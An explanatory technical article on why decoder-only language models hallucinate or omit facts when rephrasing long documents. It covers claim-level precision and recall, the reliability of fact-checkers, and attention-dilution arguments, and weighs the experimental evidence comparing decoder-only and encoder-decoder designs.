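# Hallucination when decoder-only language models rephrase long documents

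## How a model rephrases a document and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can answer questions, summarise, translate and rephrase. To rephrase a document, it writes the same content again in plainer English, a tidier layout or another style. People use this on medical notes, reports and web pages, and AI developers use it on a large scale to turn existing documents into training text for other models.

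A model's rewrite of a document usually reads well, but it may contain claims that the document does not support (hallucinations) and leave out claims that the document makes (omissions). People often conflate the idea that rewrites become less faithful as documents get longer with the idea that the decoder-only design, which most current models share, causes this decline. The two ideas need separate evidence, because fidelity could fall with length in a model of any design. Both also depend on how researchers count errors, which is not simple.

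### How the model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Someone who wants a document rephrased supplies an instruction ("rewrite this in plain English") and the document itself, the source. A decoder-only model takes these in as one sequence and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Decoder-only*, describe instruction, source and output as a single string that one network processes. If c is the instruction, x the source and y the output, the model computes at step t

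P(yₜ | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

that is, the probability of the next token given the instruction, the source and everything written so far. The instruction and the source stay the same throughout. Only the output grows. The model draws on all three through attention, an operation that weights the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weights sum to one, so source and output share a fixed total, and the mathematical case against the decoder-only design starts there.

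No step in the generation loop compares the output with the source. Errors also stay in the sequence. If the model writes "60" where the source has "40", every later token depends on both numbers.

An encoder-decoder model has two parts. The encoder reads the source and turns it into lists of numbers, and the decoder writes the output. At each step, the decoder uses one attention operation for its own earlier tokens and a separate one, cross-attention, for the encoder's numbers. Most earlier translation systems had this design, but decoder-only models have since replaced it nearly everywhere. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute this shift mostly to the success of OpenAI's GPT models rather than to any incapacity of the older design. They trained both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside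 a model), and the two performed about equally well after further training on example tasks. None of the 13 test tasks involved rewriting a long document, so the comparison does not show which kind would do so more faithfully.

### What can go wrong in a rewrite

Here is an invented source:

> The Korvin ferry began crossing the Danube in 1921. It carries up to 40 passengers. The crossing takes twelve minutes. The ferry does not run in winter. A local cooperative has owned it since 1987.

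And here is a bad rewrite of it:

> The Korvin ferry began crossing the Danube, which flows into the Black Sea, in 1921. It carries up to 60 passengers and runs all year round. A local cooperative has owned it since 1987 and restored it with a government grant.

The rewrite makes six claims.

| Claim in the rewrite | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| The ferry began crossing the Danube in 1921 | Yes |
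| The Danube flows into the Black Sea | No: true, but absent from the source |
| The ferry carries up to 60 passengers | No: altered detail |
| It runs all year round | No: contradiction |
| A local cooperative has owned it since 1987 | Yes |
| The cooperative restored it with a government grant | No: invented claim |

The twelve-minute crossing has disappeared, which is an omission. (In strict logic the altered number contradicts the source as well. It is still useful to know whether a model tends to garble figures or to reverse statements.)

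Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, define a hallucination as output that the source does not entail, meaning it could be false even if everything in the source were true. In their example, the source describes the weather as cold and wet. A paraphrase that changes wet to windy is a hallucination, but one that mentions only the cold is not, even though it omits half the content. They sort hallucinations into eleven kinds, including wrong numbers, names, dates and tenses. The survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (2025), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, also lists incompleteness separately from hallucination.

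The claim that the Danube flows into the Black Sea is true, and a reader might even welcome it, but it is a hallucination under the definition used here because the source doesn't mention it. A sentence is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true of the world, so it can be one without being the other. Being strict about this is practical because a person checking the rewrite against the source would need an atlas to confirm the claim, and the next such addition may be wrong.

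*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead gives such sentences a separate label, "Out-Dependent", for content that follows from the source only with the help of outside knowledge. In one example, a news story credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six green jackets, and a summary credits him with six Masters titles. The summary is correct, but only a reader who knows golf can tell. Across 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% on average fell into this class, while even strong 2025 models such as GPT-5 produced outright hallucinations in about 6% of sentences. The two percentages cover different sets of models, but the borderline class is large enough to change a ranking or a reported hallucination rate.

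### Factual precision and factual recall

Two fractions summarise a comparison like the one in the table:

factual precision = claims in the output that the source supports ÷ all claims in the output

factual recall = claims in the source that the output preserves ÷ all claims in the source

The bad rewrite has six claims, two of them supported, so its precision is 2/6, or 33%. The source has five claims, one per sentence, and the rewrite keeps two of them, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. A checker who mistakenly counted the Black Sea claim as supported would report a precision of 3/6, or 50%.

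Neither precision nor recall is much use alone. As *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out, a model that states a single safe fact gets a perfect precision score. "The Korvin ferry carries up to 40 passengers" would score 100% for precision but 20% for recall. A word-for-word copy of the source with ten invented sentences added would have perfect recall but only 33% precision. Some researchers combine the two scores into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 36% for the bad rewrite. F1 is convenient for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether a low score comes from poor precision or poor recall.

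The errors also affect precision and recall differently. The invented grant lowers only precision, and the missing crossing time lowers only recall. The wrong passenger number lowers both, because "60" is unsupported and the correct "40" is missing. Low recall may therefore mean that the model got many details wrong rather than left many out.

### Splitting a text into claims and checking them

Checking text claim by claim became common with *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) studied short biographies written by chatbots. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because an average ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 separate facts, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. So they split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. They assumed that support is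 never debatable and that every fact matters equally, and their score does not measure recall.

The claims in a rephrased document are checked against its source instead of Wikipedia. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used Gemini 2.5 to split original hospital notes and their rewrites into claims and judge whether each claim was supported. They checked each claim from the rewrite against the full original note, but checked each claim from the original only against the list of claims extracted from the rewrite. If something in the rewrite is left out of that list, recall drops even though the rewrite contains it.

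People could do all this by hand, but models now do most of the checking because human labor is expensive. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 for each biography of roughly 26 to 41 facts. At that rate, a document with 300 claims would cost $30 to $45.

Some of the trouble comes from splitting text into claims, because there is no natural point at which to stop. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) shows this with the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into one claim per state and then further, down to "California exists". How finely a checker splits the text affects the score. Suppose it splits the ferry's route from its starting date, and the cooperative's ownership from the year it began. The rewrite now makes eight claims, four of them supported, so precision rises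 from 33% to 50% and recall from 40% to 57%, even though neither text has changed.

Claims can also lose their context. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a man's defense of government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles becomes the claim that he "supports government regulations". The splitting instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) exclude opinions, unattributed speculation and headings from the count, so a rewrite that changed the tone of a document could still get a perfect score.

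Within these limits, models split text quite accurately. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the text, 13 made no sense out of context, and three claims were missing. A rarer fault is that the model corrects the text while splitting it. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) changed a year in each of 176 biographies of well-known people and asked a small model to list the claims. When the instructions invited corrections, 4.3% of the claims contradicted the altered text in favour of what the model had learned in training. Under ordinary instructions, the figure was between 0.2% and 0.5%, and many of those cases were false alarms. Removing the invitation from the prompt is easy, but if it is left in, the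 model may erase an error before the checking begins.

The next step is to judge each claim. This works well on single sentences. In the study by Gogoulou and colleagues, three annotators agreed closely about which English paraphrases contained a hallucination, and a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 0.90 out of 1 at identifying them. Claims from long documents are harder to judge. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) reworded summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers without changing their meaning. The scores of all six widely used automatic checkers changed to some degree when they should have stayed the same, and the checkers were least reliable on claims that resembled many different parts of the source. This is a serious problem for research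 on rephrasing, since the model is supposed to change the wording without changing the meaning. An apparent loss of fidelity in long texts could partly be a loss of accuracy in the checker.

The checkers are also hard to grade. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports ambiguous and wrongly labelled examples in the benchmarks that researchers use to grade them. Liu and colleagues call their fact-checking exploratory because it relied on one family of models and a small sample of notes, and no clinicians reviewed the results.

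One limit would remain even with a perfect checker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that splitting a text may preserve its truth but lose what it implies. For example, a rewrite of the ferry passage that only left out the winter closure would contain no false claim, but it could lead a reader to expect a ferry in January.

### Four things that "length" can mean

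"Long documents cause more errors" is really several statements, because at least four quantities go by the name of length.

Source length is the amount of text the model reads, and output length is the amount it writes. A one-paragraph summary of a court judgment has a long source and a short output. In a full rewrite, the two lengths grow together, so it is hard to tell which one causes the errors. Cutting the source into short passages does not separate their effects, because it shortens both. The argument against decoder-only models is mainly that, as the output gets longer, the model's own text accumulates and competes with the source. Evidence that models struggle with long sources does not by itself support this argument.

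A claim may appear early or late in the output, and the passage it depends on may be anywhere in the source. Min and colleagues found that the later parts of chatbot biographies were much less accurate than the earlier parts. They suggest that early errors lead to later ones, and also that biographies open with widely known facts, such as nationality and profession, which are easier to get right. Those chatbots were not rephrasing a document, so the pattern may not hold for rephrasing.

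The last quantity is the number of passes. Liu and colleagues had models rewrite hospital notes and then rewrite their own rewrites, for a total of five rounds. Errors can build up over repeated passes even when each text is short.

### Why counting by document misleads

Suppose a model gets each claim wrong with a probability of 1%, whatever the length of the text, and that errors occur independently. The chance that a text of n claims contains at least one error is

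1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of hallucinating on each claim, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hallucination is 18% in a document with 20 claims and 95% in one with 300. A study that reported the share of documents with a hallucination would therefore show a steep rise with length, even though the model's precision is 99% in both cases and it is as accurate on the last claim as on the first. This rise isn't evidence that length makes the model worse, but the 95% still matters to a hospital that needs notes with no errors.

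He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, gave models a list of claims and asked for a text that contained all of them and nothing else. On explanations with about 12 claims each, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an F1 of 93.9%, and 47.3% of its outputs were perfect. On biographies with about 50 claims, F1 was only two points lower, at 91.9%, but just 7.7% of outputs were perfect. The tasks also differ in ways other than length, which may explain the drop in F1. If we treat F1 as the chance that a single claim comes out right and assume errors are independent, we would expect about 45% of explanations and 1% of biographies to be perfect. The result for explanations is close to that estimate. More biographies were perfect than expected, perhaps because errors were concentrated in some outputs.

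Human labels can lower the error count, whereas the usual strict rule treats a whole summary as unfaithful if a single sentence is unsupported. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) compared people's verdicts on whole summaries with five models' verdicts on each sentence. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels consistently matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than the worst one. The evidence on the other two was mixed. They also examined summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which each of the five models had flagged at least one sentence, not necessarily the same one. Of the sentences flagged by all five, a manual check confirmed between 50% and 89% as real errors, depending on the benchmark. People seem to tolerate errors in a mostly accurate text. If they tolerate more as the text gets longer, which the study did not test, whole-document labels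 could hide a real decline in faithfulness, while the strict rule can show a decline that isn't real.

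## The argument that attention to the source weakens

In a decoder-only model, the source and the output share a fixed total of attention, so each new output token may leave less for the source. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theorem in *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* and tested it on small models. They call the effect attention degeneration and attribute it to the decoder-only design. A separate argument, that attention spreads too thin over any long text, applies to both decoder-only and encoder-decoder models.

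### Scores, weights and sensitivity

At each step, the model gives a score to every token it can attend to. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Here exp(s) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power s. Only the differences between scores matter, so a token that scores 2 points higher than another gets about 7.4 times its weight. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Attention transforms these vectors and outputs their weighted sum. Each layer of a model runs several of these operations, called heads.

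Fu and colleagues ask how far the attention output moves when someone nudges the vector of one source token. If xⱼ is the vector of source token j and zᵢ is the attention output at step i, the sensitivity is

Sᵢⱼ = ‖∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ‖

The expression between the bars is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in zᵢ changes with each number in xⱼ. The bars stand for its norm, a single number that measures the table's size. For small changes, the output moves at most about Sᵢⱼ times as far as the input. If the capacity in the ferry text were 90 instead of 40, a head with almost no sensitivity to that token would produce almost the same output.

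To compare the two designs, they redraw a decoder-only model as an encoder-decoder whose writing part attends to source and output in a single operation. They then assume that both designs have the same parameters, so that only the attention differs. With N source tokens and i output tokens, their bounds are

encoder-decoder: Sᵢⱼ ≤ C (1/N + √ln(1/δ))

decoder-only: Sᵢⱼ ≤ C (1/(N + i) + √ln(1/δ))

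C is a constant that depends on the model. δ is any number between 0 and 1, and each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ², so a smaller δ gives more certainty and a looser bound. The encoder-decoder bound stays the same throughout the output, while the decoder-only bound falls as i grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that a decoder-only model becomes less sensitive to its source as it writes.

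### What the theorem proves

The proof begins by showing that the sensitivity to a source token is at most C times the attention weight on that token. This step is sound because changing a source token can alter what the token contributes or how much weight it gets, and both effects shrink as its weight shrinks.

The problem is the limit on the weight itself. Fu and colleagues assume that every token is equally likely to receive attention, so the average weight is 1/N in one design and 1/(N + i) in the other. They then apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random quantity is likely to stray from its average, and this adds the term √ln(1/δ). At δ = 0.1, which corresponds to 99% certainty, that term is about 1.52, while 1/N is only 0.0033 for a 300-token source. By the time a decoder-only model has written 300 tokens, the total in the brackets has fallen from 1.5208 to 1.5191,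 or by about 0.1%.

An attention weight can never exceed 1, so a limit of 1.52 rules nothing out. The same is true for any δ below about 0.37, which covers every level of certainty above roughly 86%. The theorem is therefore correct but doesn't constrain attention weights at the levels of certainty people normally use.

Markov's inequality can repair the argument. It states that a non-negative quantity reaches 100 times its average at most 1% of the time, so the weight on a given source token is below 100/N with at least 99% probability. This limit is 0.33 for a 300-token source and falls to 0.17 once a decoder-only model has written another 300 tokens. It does shrink in the way Fu and colleagues intended, and it requires only their assumption about the average.

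Even so, a lower upper bound does not prove lower sensitivity, because the sensitivity may already have been below the new bound. The assumption of equal chances is also unrealistic, because it implies that the model has not learned which tokens to attend to. Attention in trained models is very uneven. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning only 13.5% of a model's attention went to the content of its context, while a few tokens at the start received much of the rest.

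### How much attention the output takes

Suppose attention really were uniform. The source's total share would then be N/(N + i), which gives these values at the end of four invented tasks:

| Task | Source tokens | Output tokens | Source's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rewrite | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Long rewrite | 30,000 | 30,000 | 50% |
| Summary of a long report | 30,000 | 300 | 99% |
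| Article expanded from notes | 300 | 3,000 | 9% |

By the end of a rewrite as long as its source, the model gives half its attention to the source, whether the document has 300 tokens or 30,000. If the argument is right, the end of a rewrite should therefore be less faithful than the beginning. The argument gives no reason to expect less faithful rewrites of long documents than of short ones, because the share of attention on the source depends on how much the model has written relative to the source's length.

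A weaker assumption leads to a similar decline. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied short prefixes that tell a model what tone or topic to write in. It showed that the prefix's share of attention must fall roughly in inverse proportion to total length if the average exp(score) for prefix tokens is at most a fixed multiple of the average for other tokens. Measured attention closely followed such a curve, and the prefixes also became less effective. With one method, the first half of 512-token outputs had the requested sentiment 92% of the time and the second half 75%. For 256-token outputs, the figures were 94% and 92%. *IKOD* (2025) tested eight models that describe images and found that attention to the image also declined as the description grew.

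A document is much longer than a prefix, though, and this changes the result. If the fixed multiple is k, the source's share is at most

kN / (kN + i)

If a decoder-only model gives each source token 10 times as much attention as each token of its own output (k = 10), it could still have 91% of its attention on the source at the end of a same-length rewrite. Attention to the source can decline as the output grows because the two share a fixed total, but the size of the decline depends on what the model has learned.

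### Dilution in long texts

The source's total share is also too coarse a measure for copying a detail. To write "40 passengers", a model needs the token "40", and attention to the rest of the document does not supply it. Suppose the model has to put weight w on that one token out of n, and all the other tokens have equal scores. If the token's score exceeds theirs by g, softmax gives

w = exp(g) / (exp(g) + n − 1)

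and solving for g gives

g = ln( w(n − 1) / (1 − w) )

For the token to get a weight of 90%, the gap has to be 7.9 when n is 300 and 12.5 when n is 30,000. Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3. If the gap stays at 7.9 while the text grows from 300 tokens to 30,000, the token's weight drops from 90% to 8%.

The formula still gives useful limits when the other tokens' scores differ, as they usually do. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a token gets a weight of at least w if its score exceeds every other token's by at least g. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that a token can have weight w only if the highest and lowest scores differ by at least g.

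Tokens that score almost as high as the right one take more attention away from it than ordinary text does. Bansal and colleagues show that if m other tokens score within Δ of the right one, its attention weight is at most 1/(1 + m·exp(−Δ)). For example, if nine other numbers in a timetable score as high as the right number, the right number gets at most 10% of the attention, however short the document is. Long documents usually contain more of these high-scoring tokens.

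None of this is peculiar to decoder-only models. An encoder-decoder also uses softmax when it consults the source, so it needs a larger gap for a longer source too. The difference is that a decoder-only model has its own output among the n tokens. For a weight of 0.9 on one source token, at the end of a same-length rewrite, the required gaps are:

| Source tokens | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only |
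|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 30,000 | 12.5 | 13.2 |

Going from the short document to the long one adds 4.6 in either design, while the decoder-only design adds about 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2) at both lengths. Dilution is therefore a good reason to expect trouble with long documents, but it gives little reason to attribute that trouble to the decoder-only design.

The extra amount needed could exceed 0.7 in practice, because a rewrite resembles its source and may contain many tokens that compete closely for attention. But the rewrite can also help, since a model that has already written "40 passengers" correctly can take the number from there. Bansal and colleagues prove that, in a single attention layer, a generated token can pass on a detail only to the extent that it attended to that detail. Rereading its own text therefore will not let a model recover a detail that it missed.

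### Whether trained models sharpen enough

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model cannot indefinitely offset the weakening of attention by learning to produce larger gaps between scores in longer texts. A standard model with a finite vocabulary can only produce scores within some fixed range. If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than s, no attention weight in a text of n tokens can exceed exp(s)/n, which goes to zero as n grows. The result covers any head that applies ordinary softmax to the whole text, whether or not the model is decoder-only.

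The proof does not establish how long a text has to be before this matters. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of computer code to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the range between each head's highest and lowest attention scores. The range averaged 5.7 across the heads of the smaller model and 5.8 across those of the larger one. At that length, a head needs a range of at least 10.5 to put 90% of its attention on one token, and a head with a range of 5.7 can put at most 7% on it. However, the widest ranges in the two models were 14.8 and 32.7, and a range of 12.5 can be enough to reach 90% in a text of 30,000 tokens if all the other tokens have the lowest score. Copying a detail may take only a few sharply focused heads, so these measurements leave open whether the models would lose a detail in a long document.

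They also trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 81.3% on sets of 256 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. The head had not learned to sharpen its attention for set sizes it had never seen, so the result is weaker evidence about models that train on long texts.

Bansal and colleagues tested Alibaba's open model Qwen3-4B at lengths well within its normal range. The model had to find one planted error in a log of bank transactions. As the log grew from about 500 tokens to 9,600, average attention to the relevant lines fell from 46% to 4%, and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%. They then briefly retrained the model on each log, changing only the query parameters, which help determine how much attention each token gives to the others. At the longest length, attention to the relevant lines rose to 25% and accuracy to 8.4%. Since the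 rest of the model was unchanged, this suggests that weak attention caused some of the failures. But accuracy was still low, so much of the difficulty must have other causes.

The strongest evidence against a hard limit comes from models with modified attention. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) lists four methods, including one from the Qwen models of 2023, that multiply the scores by the logarithm of the text's length or by the square of that logarithm. This makes the gaps grow at least as fast as the formula requires. Another approach replaces softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the weight on a fixed number of high-scoring tokens can then stay constant at any length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) applies related methods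 to search in large document collections. One version scales the scores with the size of the collection, and another drops all but the 256 highest-scoring documents partway through the model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, compared several kinds of attention in small decoder-only models trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. A model with ordinary attention found a single planted item every time at 8,000 tokens, 75% of the time at 32,000 and never at 128,000. HiLS, a model that selects a limited number of passages before attending to their tokens, still found the item 99% of the time at 512,000. Both models are decoder-only, so a decoder-only design does not by itself prevent a model from finding a detail in a very long text.

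Their results also show that concentrated attention is not enough. A third model, NSA, also selects passages, and its attention stayed almost as concentrated as that of HiLS. Yet it found the item only 25% of the time at 32,000 tokens, down from 89% at 8,000, because it increasingly failed to rank the right passage first. A model used to rewrite a long report would therefore need to select the right passages as well as concentrate its attention.

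### The experiments by Fu and colleagues

Since the theorem settles little, the case for attention degeneration rests mainly on experiments. Fu and colleagues trained small six-layer models and compared them on 13 translation directions, such as German to English. They used BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The encoder-decoder averaged 31.86 and the decoder-only model 30.45. On a larger dataset with four directions, the gap was wider, with scores of 21.8 and 17.1.

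They also modified the decoder-only model. One version adds an attention layer that attends only to the source, so none of that layer's attention goes to the output. Another keeps a single attention operation for source and output but lets each source token attend to the whole source instead of only to earlier tokens. The PALM model combines these two changes with some smaller ones.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Average BLEU, 13 directions |
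|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 29.3 | 30.45 |
| Decoder-only, source tokens attend both ways | 29.3 | 31.43 |
| Decoder-only, added source-only attention | 35.6 | 31.57 |
| PALM | 35.6 | 31.91 |
| Encoder-decoder | 47.1 | 31.86 |

The source-only layer closed about 79% of the gap, as expected if competition from the output were the problem. But letting source tokens attend in both directions closed about 70% without removing that competition or adding parameters. Most of the gap may therefore come from how well the model encodes the source before it generates output. The encoder-decoder is also about 60% larger than the plain decoder-only model, which may account for some of its lead.

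Fu and colleagues also tested attention degeneration more directly, by making small random changes to the source vectors and measuring how much the attention output changed. In the decoder-only model, these changes had less effect as the generated text grew longer. The encoder-decoder model did not show this decline, and PALM reduced it. These results are evidence for the decline that the theorem failed to establish, though only in small models that wrote short texts.

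To see whether the decline led to errors, they calculated a hallucination ratio for each position in the output. It is roughly the share of words that neither appear in the reference text nor usually go with a word in the source. The ratio stayed between about 5% and 7% for all models. The decoder-only model had the highest ratio and was clearly worse than the others after step 50. The translations averaged only about 22 words, so few can have reached step 50, and the result there may depend on a small number of sentences.

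A count of correct words also supports the argument. At each position in the output, between 64% and 67% of the words appeared in the reference. The decoder-only model did slightly better than the encoder-decoder early in the output and worse later on. This pattern is stronger evidence of attention degeneration than the overall BLEU scores are, because a difference in model size would more likely produce a lead that lasts throughout the output.

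The decoder-only model also produced shorter translations, averaging 21.45 words, compared with 21.85 for the encoder-decoder and 22.57 for the human references. Fu and colleagues suggest that it stops earlier because its attention to the source weakens as it generates. If so, attention degeneration could cause omissions as well as hallucinations, but the two models differ by less than half a word on average, and both produced shorter translations than the references.

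On tasks that turn structured facts into sentences, the decoder-only model often did better than the encoder-decoder. It scored higher on all five measures on the WebNLG dataset, four of five on E2E and three of five on WITA. Fu and colleagues attribute this to its training to predict the source as well as the output, which helps when both are in the same language. Without training on the source, its BLEU score on WebNLG fell from 62.9 to 60.7, just below the encoder-decoder's 61.6. A rewrite is normally in the same language as its source too, so the translation results may be a poor guide to rewriting.

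### The summarisation result

Fu and colleagues also tested the models on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The encoder-decoder scored slightly higher on single-word overlap with the reference summary (28.4 against 27.9) and had a larger lead on word-pair overlap (8.8 against 7.1). The decoder-only model scored slightly higher on the longest shared sequence of words (25.1 against 24.5). Fu and colleagues attribute the encoder-decoder's lead to attention degeneration, which they say dominates on XSum because the source is much longer than the output.

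The paper's bounds imply the opposite. The bounds for the two designs differ only in the terms 1/N and 1/(N + i), which are nearly equal when i is small compared with N. For a 400-token article and a 25-token summary, the decoder-only term is about 6% lower by the end, compared with 50% lower in a same-length translation. Under uniform attention, the source would still receive 94% of the attention when the summary ends. If attention degeneration were the main cause of the difference between the designs, that difference should be smaller on XSum than in translation.

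Dilution does not save the explanation, because a long source makes the task harder for both designs. PALM beat both models on all three measures, so its changes clearly help with summaries. They may help because the model processes the article in both directions and has an extra layer that attends to it. Summarizing is also a different task from rewriting. Studies of where errors fall in long summaries need separate treatment, because the later parts of a summary may be harder to write.

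### Larger comparisons of the two designs

Fu and colleagues' models are tiny by current standards, and few people have trained large models of both designs under similar conditions. Zhang and colleagues did so in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, which includes a test on long texts. They gave each model the first 512 tokens of eight documents and measured how well it predicted the next 7,680. The probability of the correct token often fell as the text went on, and in the decoder-only models it tended to drop sharply at some point. But on sequences shorter than about 4,000 tokens, the decoder-only models often predicted better than the encoder-decoder models.

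This looks like attention degeneration but differs in important ways. The models had trained on sequences of only 2,048 tokens, and most of the test went beyond that length. They were also continuing a document, which requires new content, rather than restating one. Finally, attention degeneration is a drift towards recent output, but here the share of attention on the five nearest tokens fell in both designs, more so in the decoder-only models. Zhang and colleagues call this fall locality decay and leave its cause open.

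They also repeated, in effect, the most informative of Fu and colleagues' translation tests. They let input tokens attend in both directions during fine-tuning, while source and output still shared one attention operation. The decoder-only models improved greatly, clearly outperforming the encoder-decoders on tasks without worked examples and roughly matching them on tasks with examples.

*T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of that sharing. The study merged the two attention operations of an encoder-decoder, so that source and output shared a single attention total, as in a decoder-only model. The model's average score on a set of benchmarks fell from 47.8 to 47.5. The merger also removed about 370 million parameters, which may explain part of the drop. If sharing one total seriously harmed everyday tasks, the drop should have been larger. The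 harm could still appear in long outputs, which such benchmarks seldom require.

The finished T5Gemma 2 models, which are encoder-decoders converted from Google's decoder-only Gemma 3 models, keep the merged attention. These scores are for the largest pair, at about 128,000 tokens. RULER mostly tests whether a model can find and track planted information, while MRCR tests whether it can reproduce a particular passage from a long conversation.

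| Test and stage of training | Gemma 3 (decoder-only) | T5Gemma 2 (encoder-decoder) |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, before instruction tuning | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MRCR, before instruction tuning | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| RULER, after instruction tuning | 46.9 | 39.5 |
| MRCR, after instruction tuning | 41.9 | 57.7 |

The encoder-decoder did better on three of the four, and Zhang, Suganthan and their co-authors see this as a special strength of the design. They credit the encoder, which devotes its parameters to understanding the input and reads it in both directions. T5Gemma 2 has no separate attention budget for the source, so that can't explain the result. The comparison is also uneven, because the converted model has a full-sized encoder as well as a full-sized decoder, it trained on about 2 trillion additional tokens, and the two models had different instruction tuning.

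Other comparisons favour encoder-decoders by modest amounts. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) reports that a converted model beat the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by about 7% after instruction tuning, while needing a similar amount of computing to run. *Return of the Encoder* (2025) found an advantage of 2% to 4% among models with up to 1 billion parameters. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), encoder-decoders also learned more from the same amount of computing, but these were diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right.

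None of these results comes from rewriting a long document, so they cannot show whether the decoder-only design makes long rewrites less faithful. One could test this by training decoder-only and encoder-decoder models on the same data, having them rewrite documents of 300, 3,000 and 30,000 tokens, and comparing factual precision and recall near the beginning and end of each output. The test would also need an encoder-decoder with merged attention. If that model lost accuracy late in its rewrites and the ordinary encoder-decoder did not, the likely cause would be that the output competes with the source for attention.

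## Measurements inside large models

Attention weights recorded while a model writes show its attention shifting from the source towards its own text as the output grows. Switching off a few attention heads makes models much worse at copying facts from a source. But most of the sources in these experiments were short, and in one study the model had usually attended to the right passage even when it hallucinated.

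### How attention falls with distance

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured attention between nearby tokens in small open models. Using Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens, they averaged the attention weight from each token to the token a given distance before it, across all layers and heads. In OPT-1.3B, a 2022 model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average fell 38%, from 1.13% at a distance of 5 tokens to 0.70% at 10 tokens. It fell more steeply in two other models.

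| Distance (tokens) | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 45% | 38% |
| 20 | 76% | 67% | 58% |
| 50 | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| 80 | 92% | 90% | 82% |

*Fall in average attention, compared with a distance of 5 tokens*

The attention curve flattens after about 50 tokens, so 19% of the initial level remained at 95 tokens. If attention had kept falling by 38% every five tokens, only 0.02% would have remained. Dangal and Shakya note that part of the fall is arithmetic, since the attention weights sum to one.

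When a rewrite follows the order and length of its source, the passage the model needs is always about one source-length back, or 300 tokens for a short document and 30,000 for a long one. If attention kept falling with distance, that would be a reason to expect worse rewrites of long documents. But these measurements stop at 95 tokens, where the curve is nearly flat, and they come from small models without instruction training, so they provide almost no evidence about how a current model attends to a passage 30,000 tokens back.

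Dangal and Shakya also tested whether raising the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks would improve results. They suspected these tokens of carrying context forward. The change raised attention to them by 16% to 24% at a distance of 5 tokens, the only distance checked. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve. OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

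They conclude that the average decline in attention is "largely descriptive" and that raising attention will not by itself fix errors. The experiment is decent evidence against boosting attention to function words throughout a model. It does not settle whether directing attention to the right fact would help, which it did slightly in the transaction-log experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

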